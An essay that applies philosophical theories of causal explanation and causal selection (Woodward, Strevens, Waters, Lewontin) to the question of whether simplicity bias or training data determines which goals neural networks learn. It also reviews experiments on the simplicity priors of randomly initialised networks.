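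C and E are variables, which for Woodward can be anything with at least two possible values. Franklin-Hall (2016) points out in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’* that the criterion is easy to meet. Tickling causes laughter if starting or stopping it would change whether someone laughs in at least one set of circumstances, even though it has no effect on people who are furious or in a coma.

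Explaining a particular event requires more than showing that a factor is a cause in general. The factor must actually have had the value we cite, and changing that value must change the outcome in the circumstances of the case. If simplicity affects agents that start from random weights, it is a cause of learned goals in general. But it didn't cause the goal of the agent that had inherited "go right", because changing which goal was simpler would not have changed that agent's goal. Woodward's account therefore gives the right answer in a case where Strevens's procedure seems to go wrong.

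### Conditions on an intervention

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the number of distinguishing episodes affects which goal an agent learns. Her intervention is her choice of that number. It has to meet four conditions of Woodward's, which Jansson (2014), in *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement*, quotes in full:

1. Her choice causes the number of distinguishing episodes.
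2. It overrides whatever would otherwise have fixed that number, such as a random level generator.
3. It affects the learned goal only by way of that number. If she adds distinguishing episodes on top of the ordinary ones, training also gets longer, which might change the goal by itself. She should replace ordinary episodes instead.
4. It is statistically independent of other causes of the goal that work by another route. If she gives more distinguishing episodes to larger networks, she won't know whether the episodes or the size of the network made the difference.

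Assigning networks to conditions at random is the usual way to meet the fourth condition.

Woodward's conditions use the word "cause", so they can't reduce causation to something else. Jansson argues that this circularity is harmless as long as nobody claims that the conditions provide such a reduction. To apply them, a researcher has to know something about other causal links, such as whether longer training affects goals, but she doesn't need to know already whether simplicity bias determines which goals models learn.

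The third condition is hard to meet for simplicity bias. Replacing a network's activation function, the operation each unit applies to its input, may weaken the network's bias toward functions with short descriptions. It may also change how fast the network learns, or whether it can learn the task. If the agents then learn a different goal, any of these changes could be responsible.

Sometimes a theory can separate effects that no physical manipulation could. Any process that moved the moon might also disturb the tides directly, but Newtonian mechanics lets us subtract that disturbance and calculate how a larger orbit alone would change the tides. Woodward accepts that calculation as enough to support the claim that the moon's orbit affects the tides. Nobody has a theory of training that precise, so researchers have to use further training runs to measure the side effects of changing a factor.

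### What-if questions and invariance

For Woodward, an explanation has to let us answer what he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". It combines a general relationship with the actual values of the variables, so that we can work out how the outcome would have differed if those values had. One such relationship is Hooke's law, F = −kX, where X is how far someone has stretched a spring, k is the spring's stiffness, and F is the force with which it pulls back. If a spring with a stiffness of 2 newtons per centimetre pulls with 6 newtons, the explanation is that someone has stretched it by 3 centimetres. Under the same law, it would have pulled with 4 newtons if they had stretched it by 2 centimetres.

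This requirement also excludes irrelevant facts. In a well-known example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. The pills don't explain this, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them.

Hooke's law fails if we stretch the spring so far that it breaks. Woodward uses the term "invariance" for the range of changes over which a generalisation continues to hold. Newton's law of gravitation is invariant over a much wider range than Hooke's law, though it too fails where general relativity becomes important. Woodward (1997) stresses that invariance is different from being a law of nature. Hitchcock and Woodward's *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* describes a threshold of invariance. Above it, the more invariant a generalisation is, the more deeply it explains. An equation relating a plant's height to the water and fertiliser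 it receives is just above the threshold. A rule about simplicity and learned goals could likewise explain the goals of small game-playing agents even if it broke down in larger networks.

An explanation's invariance is distinct from how many kinds of system it applies to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward holds that an explanation of how a neural circuit behaves in one kind of animal gets no deeper if other animals turn out to have the same circuit, because we learn nothing more about what the original circuit's behaviour depends on. Jansson and Saatsi (2019), in *Explanatory Abstractions*, make a similar point about a mother who can't divide 23 strawberries equally among three children. The explanation accounts for her failure because it shows which numbers would have worked, such as 21 or 24, not because it holds regardless of what strawberries are made of.

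By this standard, "the proxy was simpler" is a thin explanation of why an agent learned to go right. It leaves out how much simpler the intended goal would have had to be, or how many distinguishing episodes would have been needed, to change the result. Both can be calculated from the formula in the small model, although its numbers are invented.

### Variable or part of the generalisation?

When someone pulls on a single spring, the stretch X varies and the stiffness k stays the same, so k is part of the generalisation linking stretch to force. If they can swap the spring for a stiffer one, k becomes a variable too.

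"Simplicity bias" is ambiguous in the same way. We can see this by adding a strength, s, to the small model:

L = n·b − s·ΔK + h

The other terms are as before, and s is how many bits of log-odds a goal loses for each extra bit of length. In the earlier calculations, s was 1.

On one reading, the bias is a variable that a researcher can set by choosing the architecture, the activation function or the scale of the starting weights. "Simplicity bias caused this agent to learn the proxy" then means that the proxy would have been less likely under a weaker bias. With ΔK = 4, b = 0.5 and no head start, the chances of the intended goal are:

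| Distinguishing episodes | No bias (s = 0) | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 94% | 50% | 6% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even with 40 episodes, the bias counts as a cause by Woodward's criterion, because raising s above 5 would put the proxy ahead. The bias can therefore meet the criterion even if it hardly matters over the range found in real networks.

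On the other reading, s is fixed, like the stiffness of a single spring, and the causes are factors that vary between runs, such as the number of distinguishing episodes and the relative simplicity of the available goals. "Simplicity bias explains the learned goal" then means that the goal depends on those factors in roughly the way the formula describes. This could be true even if nobody could weaken the bias. But the bias would no longer compete with the data as an explanation, because it doesn't vary. Anyone who claims that simplicity bias is the main determinant therefore has to specify which varying factor they mean, the strength of the bias or the relative simplicity of the goals.

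Woodward's theory allows abstract causes, so simplicity's abstractness does not rule it out as a cause on either reading. For example, he counts the parental investment each sex requires among the causes of the equal numbers of males and females in many species, because changing that requirement would change the ratio.

A researcher who varies the simplicity bias by changing the architecture still has to show that the architecture affects goals through that bias. Woodward defines X as a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if changing X would change Y while interventions hold the other variables in the set fixed. If two architectures are equally biased toward short descriptions and their agents still learn different goals, the architecture also affects goals in some other way.

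On Woodward's account, the verdict on simplicity bias depends on which variables the researcher includes. Strevens has argued that Woodward's theory makes causal facts relative to a perspective. *Interventionism Defended* describes this objection and Woodward's reply that the relativity is not problematic. For training experiments, this dependence is a reason to state the variables in advance.

### When "simple" means "learned first"

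Woodward requires that an effect's dependence on its cause be neither logical nor conceptual. This rules out using simplicity to explain which goal a network learns first if the simpler goal is defined as whichever one it learns first. Under that definition, "the proxy was simpler but the network learned the intended goal first" is a contradiction. Simplicity and order of learning therefore fail Franklin-Hall's test, which counts two variables as distinct only if every combination of their values is logically and metaphysically possible. She applies it to two causes of a car crash, a wet road and an angry driver, but it works equally well for a cause and its effect. No intervention could change which goal is simpler and show whether the order of learning changes as a result, because under this definition they are the same fact.

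Carlsmith calls this defect trivial simplicity. It can arise less obviously when a researcher picks the programming language for measuring description length after seeing the results, since she may be able to pick one that makes the learned goal come out shorter. Explaining a goal by its ease of learning is also circular if she measures that ease in the run she wants to explain. She can avoid this by training some agents with the coin in random places, so that only seeking the coin is rewarded, and others with no coin and a reward at the right-hand end. How long each group takes is a separate measure of how easy each goal is to learn. She can then predict which goal agents will learn when both goals earn full reward, and that prediction could be wrong.

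Even with an independent measure, a formula doesn't show the direction of causation. We can use the small model to infer that an agent that learned the proxy probably had a simpler proxy available. We can also infer a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Likewise, what the agent learned doesn't explain the description length of either goal, because retraining it to seek coins wouldn't change those lengths.

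### Designing a clean test

To show that simplicity makes the difference, an experiment has to change the relative simplicity of two goals while holding the data, the reward and the fit of each goal constant. This is difficult because a goal's description length in a given language is mathematically fixed, so nobody can shorten "get the coin" without changing the goal or the language. But a researcher can change how hard each goal is to express in terms of the network's inputs.

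Imagine a version of CoinRun in which the agent receives a list of numbers instead of a picture. In version A, the list gives the distance to the right-hand end plainly and gives the coin's position in a code that takes several operations to undo. In version B, the coin's position is plain and the distance is in code. The levels and rewards are the same in both versions, and no level separates the goals. Suppose that the intended goal is 4 bits longer than the proxy in A and 4 bits shorter in B. Then:

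L(A) = n·b − 4s + h

L(B) = n·b + 4s + h

L(B) − L(A) = 8s

The terms for the data and the head start cancel, so the difference between the versions depends only on how strongly training favours the shorter goal. If s is 1 and there is no head start, the intended goal's share rises from 6% to 94%. If training has no simplicity bias and the agents learn the proxy because of a 4-bit head start, the share is 6% in both versions.

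The cancellation works only if the change of code does not affect the head start, as Woodward's third condition requires. Coding the coin's position might slow learning or leave some agents unable to find coins. The researcher should therefore check that agents trained on either goal alone can master it in both versions. A control version with both quantities coded would help show whether decoding has effects of its own.

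She also needs enough runs, since Woodward's criterion covers changes in probability. If s were only 1/8, the difference would be 1 bit, and with no head start the intended goal's share would rise from 41% to 59%. She would need about 130 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level.

The inputs in A and B carry the same information but are not identical. A researcher who wants identical inputs could instead compare two architectures that make different goals easy to express, but she would then have to rule out the architectures' other effects. With either design, a positive result would support the tie-break claim but give little support to the main-determinant claim, because both designs leave out the distinguishing episodes that would compete with simplicity.

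### The objection that more detail always wins

Woodward links an explanation's depth to the range of what-if questions it answers. Weslake (*Explanatory Depth*, 2010) and Franklin-Hall object that this always favours the most detailed explanation. In Weslake's example, a gas expands when someone pulls back a piston. We could explain its new pressure by following about 6 × 10²³ molecules through their collisions, or by using the ideal gas law, which relates pressure to volume and temperature. Woodward prefers the gas law because it shows when the pressure would have been different. Weslake answers that the laws governing the molecules already determine the pressure for every possible starting state, so the molecular explanation contains this information too. Applied to training, the objection is that the code, the data and the starting weights determine what would happen under any change,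 and so explain a learned goal better than any statement about simplicity.

Woodward also proposed that a good explanation cites a cause that is "proportional" to its effect, meaning just enough to produce it. Franklin-Hall considers a car that crashed on a bend at 50 mph and would have crashed at any speed over 30. We could describe the cause with a variable whose values are "over 30 mph" and "not over 30 mph", or with one whose values are "50 mph" and "20 mph". Changing either variable changes whether the car crashes, and she argues that proportionality as Woodward defined it gives no reason to prefer the more general description or the more specific one. She also argues that requiring the values to cover all the possibilities leads to explanations so general that they are almost empty.

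In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) agrees that his definition was inadequate and replaces it with one based on how fully a causal claim captures the conditions under which the effect varies. The new definition favours "over 30 mph" because that claim also covers what would happen at 40.

His main reply to the charge about detail is that an explanation has to show what the outcome depends on, not just make an answer derivable in principle. The physicist Richard Feynman helped create the theory that describes electrons, but in the mid-1950s he said he didn't understand why superconductivity occurred. He lacked a worked-out account of what superconductivity depends on, which John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later supplied.

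The reply works less well for training runs than for superconductors. A researcher can rerun the code with a change and record every update to the weights. Woodward also allows an explanation to display a derivation that no human can follow, so a large enough collection of these records might count as a very deep explanation.

Conditional irrelevance, which Woodward develops in the same paper, is a better defence. Fine details may affect an outcome and yet make no further difference once we know the coarser facts, much as the temperature and pressure of a gas make most facts about its molecules irrelevant to its large-scale behaviour. If, given the data and the relative simplicity of the goals, the odds of each goal stay the same whatever the individual weights are, we can leave the weights out. Experiments can settle whether the odds do stay the same. Weslake also limits his criticism to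 the idea that answering what-if questions is the only dimension of depth, and he acknowledges that Woodward doesn't claim this.

### Where the two theories disagree

Newton's law of gravitation gives the pull between two bodies but not what produces it. For Woodward, the law explains the planets' motions because it shows how those motions would change if the masses or distances did. Strevens suspects that an explanation which gives only the form of the dependence lacks cohesion, because very different mechanisms could produce the same inverse-square pull. He would put the dependence in the framework, so that the law explains how planets move *given* that bodies attract each other in this way. Woodward and Strevens therefore disagree about whether the mechanism behind the pull is relevant to a standalone explanation of the orbits.

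Jansson thinks that both theories have trouble with Newton's position. Newton claimed to have explained the motions of the heavens and the tides while saying he did not know the cause of gravity. On her reading, both theories make the explanation depend on a causal interpretation that he declined to give. A researcher who had run the clean test would be better placed than Newton, having changed the relative simplicity of the goals and observed the result.

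Woodward's and Strevens's accounts also differ on the mixed case that fails Strevens's cohesion test. In that case, one group of networks learns the simpler goal because of that goal's share of parameter space, and another group learns it because the features it uses happen to develop first. Woodward would count relative simplicity as a cause in both groups, whereas Strevens could accept it as an explanation only within a framework that takes the two mechanisms for granted.

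Woodward's account seems the better guide to whether simplicity makes a difference, because changing which goal was simpler would change what the networks learned. Strevens's standard matters more for predicting whether the pattern will hold when training changes. A change to the optimiser might alter the order in which features develop without changing parameter space, and the pattern could then fail in one group of networks but hold in the other.

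## Saying that one cause matters more than another

Simplicity can meet Woodward's criterion for a cause and still have little effect on which goals models learn in real training. Calling it the main determinant means ranking it above the other causes, and Woodward's criterion doesn't rank causes.

Since John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth century, philosophers have discussed "causal selection", which means singling out some causes and leaving the rest in the background. A match lights because someone strikes it and because there is oxygen in the room, but most people mention only the striking. According to *Causal selection in context* (2025), most philosophers who discuss such choices conclude that they are pragmatic in some sense, but disagree about whether this makes them arbitrary. If the choices are arbitrary, researchers who disagree about whether simplicity or the data determined a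 model's goal have nothing to settle by experiment.

### Actual and potential difference-makers

The philosopher C. Kenneth Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, argued that singling out one cause can rest on more than our interests. His example was genetics, where biologists single out genes even though other parts of the cell are just as necessary for producing a trait. Waters applies Woodward's idea of a cause to a particular population. A potential difference-maker is anything that would change the outcome if someone changed it. An actual difference-maker is a factor that varies in the population and whose variation accounts for the variation in the outcome.

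His example is the fruit flies that early geneticists bred to study eye colour. Many things inside a fly's cells could change its eye colour, but only one of them, a gene, actually varied in the experimental population. That gene was the actual difference-maker, whatever the geneticists were interested in.

We can build similar populations of training runs from the small model. With b = 0.5 and no head start, L = n/2 − ΔK, and training favours the intended goal when L is above zero. In population A, the intended goal is either 2 or 10 bits longer than the proxy, and training includes either 0 or 40 distinguishing episodes.

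| Population A | ΔK = 2 | ΔK = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | L = −2, proxy | L = −10, proxy |
| n = 40 | L = +18, intended goal | L = +10, intended goal |

The data and simplicity both vary in this population, but only variation in the data changes which goal is favoured. Simplicity still affects the odds. Without distinguishing episodes, the intended goal has a 20% chance when ΔK is 2 and a 0.1% chance when it is 10. But ΔK would have to fall outside the range found in this population to change which goal is favoured, so it is only a potential difference-maker for that outcome.

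In population B, the intended goal is 4 bits shorter or longer than the proxy, and there are at most 4 distinguishing episodes.

| Population B | ΔK = −4 | ΔK = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | L = +4, intended goal | L = −4, proxy |
| n = 4 | L = +6, intended goal | L = −2, proxy |

Here only simplicity changes which goal is favoured, although training works in exactly the same way. Two researchers, one studying population A and the other population B, could each be right about their own agents but contradict each other about training in general. In a population whose runs differ only in their random seeds, as in maze experiments that trained many agents the same way, neither factor would be an actual difference-maker.

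In *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, Robert Northcott (2009) objects that Waters's account still depends on our interests. Waters had anticipated the complaint that we choose the population to suit ourselves. He replied that this choice only specifies the effect we want to explain, and that the causes of that effect are still a matter of fact. Northcott answers that the choice also restricts the causes. Lacking a certain protein could change a fly's eye colour too, and it is left out of the explanation only because no fly in the chosen population lacked it. Similarly, choosing population B means deciding that nobody adds 40 distinguishing episodes.

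Northcott seems right about this, but he also accepts that once someone has chosen a population, it is a matter of fact which factors are its actual difference-makers. That is most of what we need for learned goals, because someone who says that simplicity made the difference can specify in which runs, and others can check the claim.

### When either change would have been enough

A population can have several actual difference-makers. Some critics object that Waters treats DNA sequences as the only specific actual difference-maker for gene products, when other molecules in the cell also qualify. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* replies that they misread Waters, for whom DNA was only the leading example. Population C has two actual difference-makers because it combines the simplicity gaps of population B with the distinguishing episodes of population A.

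| Population C | ΔK = −4 | ΔK = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | L = +4, intended goal | L = −4, proxy |
| n = 40 | L = +24, intended goal | L = +16, intended goal |

The model learns the proxy in only one cell, where the proxy is simpler and no episodes distinguish it from the intended goal. If either fact had been different, the model would have learned the intended goal.

We can try to divide the credit by starting from the opposite cell, with 40 episodes and a shorter intended goal, and making the two changes one at a time. If we remove the episodes first, the intended goal stays ahead until we change ΔK, so simplicity gets all the credit. If we change ΔK first, the data get all the credit. Averaging the two results would give each factor half, but nothing about the runs requires us to treat the two orders alike.

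The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, thought such divisions were meaningless when causes interact. If two men build a wall and both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But suppose one man only prepares mortar while his partner does all the bricklaying. Comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would then be an absurd way to measure their shares of the work. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height are due to his genes.

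### Analysis of variance

Scientists usually get around this problem by asking a different question. Instead of dividing up one man's height, they ask how much of the variation in height across a population goes with variation in genes and how much with variation in environment. The technique is called analysis of variance, and it splits each individual's deviation from the average like this:

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

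Y is the individual's height, μ is the average height in the population, G is the average for people with the same genes, and E is the average for people in the same environment. GE is the interaction, the part that the two separate averages don't account for, and e is whatever is left, such as measurement error.

To apply this to population C, we can score a kind of run 1 if training favours the intended goal and 0 if it favours the proxy. If the four kinds are equally common, the average score is 0.75. The average is 0.5 both among runs without distinguishing episodes and among runs with the longer intended goal. The kind of run that favours the proxy scores 0.75 below the overall average, and we can attribute 0.25 of that difference to each of the data, simplicity and their interaction. Each also accounts for a third of the variance across the whole population.

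Now suppose some kinds of run become more common than others, while the table stays the same.

| Make-up of population C | Data | Simplicity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of run equally common | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% of runs have no distinguishing episodes | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| 90% of runs have the longer intended goal | 82% | 9% | 9% |

(In the last two rows, the other factor is still evenly split.) Lewontin calls analysis of variance "local" because its results depend on how common each genotype and each environment is in the population at the time. We therefore can't in general learn from them how the causes work.

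He was particularly worried about heritability, the share of variance that goes with genetic differences. A trait can have a heritability of 1.0 and still change completely with a simple change of environment, which is how inborn errors of metabolism can be treatable. Yet people often assume that changing the environment can do little about a highly heritable trait. The same mistake is easy to make about learned goals. If no run in population C had any distinguishing episodes, simplicity would account for all of the variance in the favoured goal, yet adding 40 such episodes to every run would put the intended goal ahead in all of them.

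Lewontin also shows that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. In population C, the variance of the score is about 0.19 when all four kinds of run are equally common. If no run has distinguishing episodes, it rises to 0.25, because the runs are then split evenly between the two goals. A factor can also have a small share of the variance either because it hardly matters or because it hardly varied, and analysis of variance can't distinguish the two. A study might find that simplicity had little effect on learned goals only because all its candidate goals were about equally simple.

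Lewontin wanted scientists to study the norm of reaction instead, which is the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The tables for the three populations are small norms of reaction. Nobody can measure one for complex human traits, because nobody can test the same genotype in a variety of environments. Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky came close with fruit flies by measuring how well larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. The survival curves often crossed, so the best chromosome at one temperature could do worse than others at another. Norms of reaction are easier to measure for networks, because researchers can rerun the training.

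### What can be said for comparing variances

Someone interested in a particular population may want a local answer. A company that has trained a thousand agents, some that chase coins and some that run to the wall, can sensibly ask what accounts for the differences among them, even if the answer would be different for another thousand. Lewontin himself allows that variance analysis can help predict how fast selection will change a population, though he didn't think this was a pressing problem in human genetics.

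Even Northcott, who has repeatedly argued against using these statistics to measure the strength of causes, defends comparing causes. In *Pearson's Wrong Turning* (2005) he distinguishes two conceptions of how effective a cause is and says that both can be useful. He objects that the standard statistical measures address only one of them and don't fully capture even that. In a later paper he extends Lewontin's critique and proposes a replacement for analysis of variance.

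Lewontin also makes an exception for causes whose effects add, as the effects on L do in the small model. In population C, 40 distinguishing episodes always raise L by 20 bits, and the change in ΔK always shifts it by 8 bits, however common each kind of run is. If we analyse L instead of the favoured goal, there is no interaction, and the data account for 86% of the variance when all four kinds of run are equally common.

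But the shares come out at 86% and 14% in population A as well, where simplicity never flips the favoured goal. The favoured goal changes only when L crosses zero, and the variance of L doesn't show whether a change makes it cross. A researcher also can't infer from a narrow range of conditions that the effects on the goal add. In population B, the favoured goal shows no interaction, because simplicity settles it in every cell. Someone who had studied only runs with 0 to 4 distinguishing episodes might conclude that the two factors never interact, but that conclusion would be false for runs with 40. Lewontin also warned that a restricted range of environments usually leads people to severely underestimate interaction.

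### Adding up the pushes

In classical physics, an effect can be divided between its causes without reference to a population. Elliott Sober begins his 1988 essay *Apportioning causal responsibility* by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. This question has an answer because Newton's law gives the gravitational force, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force, and the two add up to the total. The answer depends only on the particle and its surroundings, not on how other particles elsewhere are moving. Height can't be divided between genes and environment in this way, because no pair of laws assigns a separate amount of it to each.

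The terms of L look like forces. In a run with 40 distinguishing episodes and an intended goal that is 4 bits longer than the proxy, the episodes push 20 bits towards the intended goal and the extra length pushes 4 bits towards the proxy. The data therefore contribute more than the difference in length, and this comparison doesn't require any other runs.

In the run from population C that favours the proxy, though, this way of counting attributes the result entirely to simplicity, because there are no distinguishing episodes and so the data push in neither direction. Yet adding 40 such episodes would have reversed the result. Similarly, a missing guard rail doesn't push a car off the road, but a rail would have kept it on. What pushed the run towards the proxy is a separate question from what would have prevented that outcome, and designers who want to avoid goal misgeneralisation will care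 more about prevention.

Real training also has no counterpart to Coulomb's law. The formula's value of half a bit per distinguishing episode is a stipulation, and nobody can calculate from a level how strongly it will influence a given network.

### Stability, proportionality and specificity

Woodward compares causal relationships without dividing credit among causes. One of his criteria is stability, or invariance under changes in background conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of smoking, which causes lung cancer in people with different diets and environments. In the small model, changing ΔK from 4 to −4 flips the favoured goal only if there are fewer than 8 distinguishing episodes. Raising the number of episodes from 0 to 40 flips it only if ΔK is between 0 and 20. We can't say which relationship is more stable in practice without knowing which of these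 backgrounds are common.

Proportionality, the requirement that a cause be just enough for its effect, is a standard for describing a cause, not for ranking it against others.

Specificity is how finely a cause controls its effect. Marcel Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, illustrates it with light switches. A dimmer controls a lamp more specifically than a toggle switch because its many positions lead to many levels of brightness. Similarly, changing a DNA sequence can change which protein a cell makes, whereas RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, affects only whether and how quickly the cell makes the protein.

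In a game like CoinRun, the choice of what to reward is probably more like the dimmer. Designers who put coins, gems and keys in varied places could reward any one of them and get an agent that seeks it. The strength of the simplicity bias is more like the enzyme, since raising it favours whichever goal is already simplest. The relative simplicity of the goals might also be a specific cause, but only if someone could make any chosen goal the simplest. Specific causes are useful for control, but Woodward doesn't claim that they are always more important.

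In 2015, Paul Griffiths, Arnaud Pocheville and colleagues, in *Measuring causal specificity*, proposed measuring specificity with information theory, as the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the effect:

I(Ĉ; E) = Σ p(ĉ) Σ p(e | ĉ) · log₂ [ p(e | ĉ) / p(e) ]

The outer sum runs over the settings of the cause and the inner sum over the outcomes. Here p(ĉ) is how often an intervention sets the cause to c, p(e | ĉ) is the chance of outcome e when it does, and p(e) is the chance of e overall. The result is how much learning the setting of the cause reduces our uncertainty about the effect, on average, in bits. A toggle switch that is equally likely to be on or off gives 1 bit. A dimmer with eight equally likely positions, each with its own brightness, gives 3 bits.

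Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity is well defined only when each state of the cause has a stated probability. Suppose ΔK is always 4 and a researcher sets the number of distinguishing episodes to 0 or 40. The model then has a 6% chance of learning the intended goal without the episodes and a chance of over 99.9% with them. If she uses each setting in half the runs, the specificity of the data for the learned goal is 0.84 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two goals. If she leaves out the episodes in 90% of runs, specificity falls to 0.33 bits, and if she always leaves them out, it is zero.

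She could spread her interventions evenly over the possible settings to measure how much control she could have. Or she could match the frequencies in ordinary training runs, which would bring the measure close to Waters's idea of an actual difference-maker. The formula works with either choice and doesn't determine which is better.

### Which runs, and over what range?

The claim that simplicity is "the main determinant" of learned goals is therefore not definitely true or false until someone specifies a population of training runs and how much the factors vary within it. Simplicity is the main determinant of the favoured goal in population B but not in population A. In population C, the answer depends on how common each kind of run is.

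Langosco and colleagues come close to specifying a population when they attribute misgeneralisation in realistic tasks mostly to inductive biases. They argue that nearly every such task has varied training situations and a misleading proxy. If so, on Waters's account, these features can't explain why misgeneralisation happens in some of the tasks and not others. But the same reasoning could apply to the strength of the simplicity bias. If designers mostly use similar networks and optimisers, that strength hardly varies either, and the differences between tasks would have to come from something else, such as how simple the available goals are or how many distinguishing levels the designers included.

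To rank simplicity against the data, a researcher has to vary both over ranges that resemble the training she wants to draw conclusions about. It would also help if she published the whole table of results, not just the shares of variance. The realistic ranges may change over time. If designers learn that including a few levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy prevents models from learning the proxy, they will start to include such levels, and a factor that had been the same in every run will become an actual difference-maker.

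## Networks built with a stronger or weaker simplicity bias

The strength of the simplicity bias may hardly vary in ordinary training, but researchers can vary it by building networks that few designers would choose. These experiments are the strongest evidence that simplicity affects what networks learn. Most of them use classifiers, networks that assign a label to each input, so they test which function or feature a network learns rather than which goal.

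### How often random weights compute each function

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, chose a task small enough that they could list all of a function's outputs. Each input is a string of seven bits and each output is a single bit, so there are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. The researchers picked a target function, trained a network on 64 of the inputs until it got them all right, and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and one picked at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs.

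They also drew 100 million sets of random weights, without training, and recorded which function the network computed with each. How often a function appeared gives an estimate of its share of parameter space, which they call the prior, P(f). To measure a function's complexity, K, they wrote its 128 outputs in a row and estimated how much Lempel-Ziv compression, a common method for compressing files, would shrink the row. If a function always outputs 0, its row shrinks to almost nothing, so its K is low.

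In an ordinary network the prior is roughly proportional to 2^(−K), so each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability. But the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. These effects cancel, so a network with random weights is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. Any one simple function is still far more likely than any one complex function, because the same total probability is divided among fewer functions. Simple functions did come up often when measured, which the Levin bound alone does not imply.

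### Weakening the bias

Mingard and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found this bias but could not change it much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. They varied the bias by using networks with the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve whose output stays between −1 and 1, and drawing the starting weights from a bell curve with standard deviation σ_w. When σ_w is small, a tanh network is in an "ordered" regime, where similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. As σ_w rises, the network enters a "chaotic" regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the prior favours simple functions less strongly.

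The main comparison was between networks with σ_w = 1, which have a prior much like that of ordinary networks, and networks with σ_w = 8. Even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Yet the networks with σ_w = 8 did significantly worse than those with σ_w = 1 on simple targets. Both did badly on very complex targets.

The network is bad at learning simple functions, despite its strong bias towards them, because the bias no longer offsets the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. Suppose each extra bit of complexity divided a function's probability by 2^0.8 instead of 2. The functions of complexity K would together have a probability proportional to 2^K × 2^(−0.8K), or 2^(0.2K). As a group, functions that were 50 bits more complex would then be about 1,000 times as likely, even though each was far less likely than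 a simple one.

For each of several targets, Mingard and colleagues trained networks from 1,000 random starting points. The function they learned most often was typically simpler than the target when σ_w = 1, while the learned functions were typically more complex than the target when σ_w = 8. In one comparison, with 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples, networks with σ_w = 1 never learned a function with complexity much above 70, and those with σ_w = 8 never learned one with complexity much below 70.

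This shows a limitation of the small model, which allows only two goals. If a vast number of complicated goals also fit the training, weakening the bias makes the simple proxy less likely, but most of the lost probability may go to those other goals. A designer who weakened the bias to prevent goal misgeneralisation might then get an agent that pursues neither the proxy nor the intended goal.

Mingard and colleagues saw a similar pattern with images. Networks made more errors as σ_w rose, whether they were trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. The researchers could not make the bias much stronger than usual, so these experiments compare a normal bias only with weaker ones.

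### Predicting the result from the prior and the data

Larger starting weights might also change how gradient descent proceeds. If so, the experiment would fail Woodward's third condition, which requires an intervention to affect the outcome only through the factor of interest. The best reply is a prediction that Mingard and colleagues made without using any training results.

Suppose a function disagrees with the target on a fraction ε of all inputs. Its chance of agreeing with the target on m randomly chosen training inputs is about (1 − ε)^m. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a 19% chance of fitting 16 training examples, but only a 0.1% chance of fitting 64. The researchers combined this with the prior to predict how often a trained network would end up at each level of complexity:

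share of runs at complexity K ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m

P(K) is the total prior probability of all functions of complexity K, and the average covers the five functions of that complexity with the fewest errors. Using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference.

The prior comes from untrained networks and the other factor from the target function, so the prediction could easily have failed. It matched the main trends in what trained networks learned, for several targets and training-set sizes and for both values of σ_w. The change in the prior is therefore enough to explain most of the change in what the networks learned. Networks with the ReLU activation function, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, would make a useful control. Raising σ_w barely changes their prior, so if large weights did harm in some way other than by changing the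 prior, these networks should show that harm too.

This prediction has the same structure as the small model's formula. Taking logarithms turns (1 − ε)^m into a penalty that grows by a fixed amount with each training example, about 0.15 bits if ε is 10%. The main difference is that the researchers measured the quantities instead of inventing them.

The result also adds the step that "the simplest function that fits" needed to count as an explanation in Strevens's sense. In these small networks, simple functions fill more of parameter space, and training finds functions roughly in proportion to the space they fill. Networks that fitted the same data from different starting points still learned many different functions, so the tie-break claim holds here only as a matter of probability.

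### Does the optimiser add anything?

The prediction leaves out the optimiser. Chris Mingard, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and two co-authors had defended this simplification in 2021, in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. They compared the probability that training with SGD ends at a given function with the probability that a network with random weights computes that function, given that it fits the training data. They reported that the two probabilities were about equal for many datasets and architectures, with smaller deviations caused by factors such as the tuning of training settings.

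Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues also argue in *Neural Redshift* (2024) that gradient descent may help networks to generalise but doesn't seem necessary. They cite work by Chiang and colleagues in which networks with random weights generalised well as long as they fitted the training data. In their own replication, the result held with a different measure of error, but not when they substituted an architecture they had designed to have no bias towards low frequencies.

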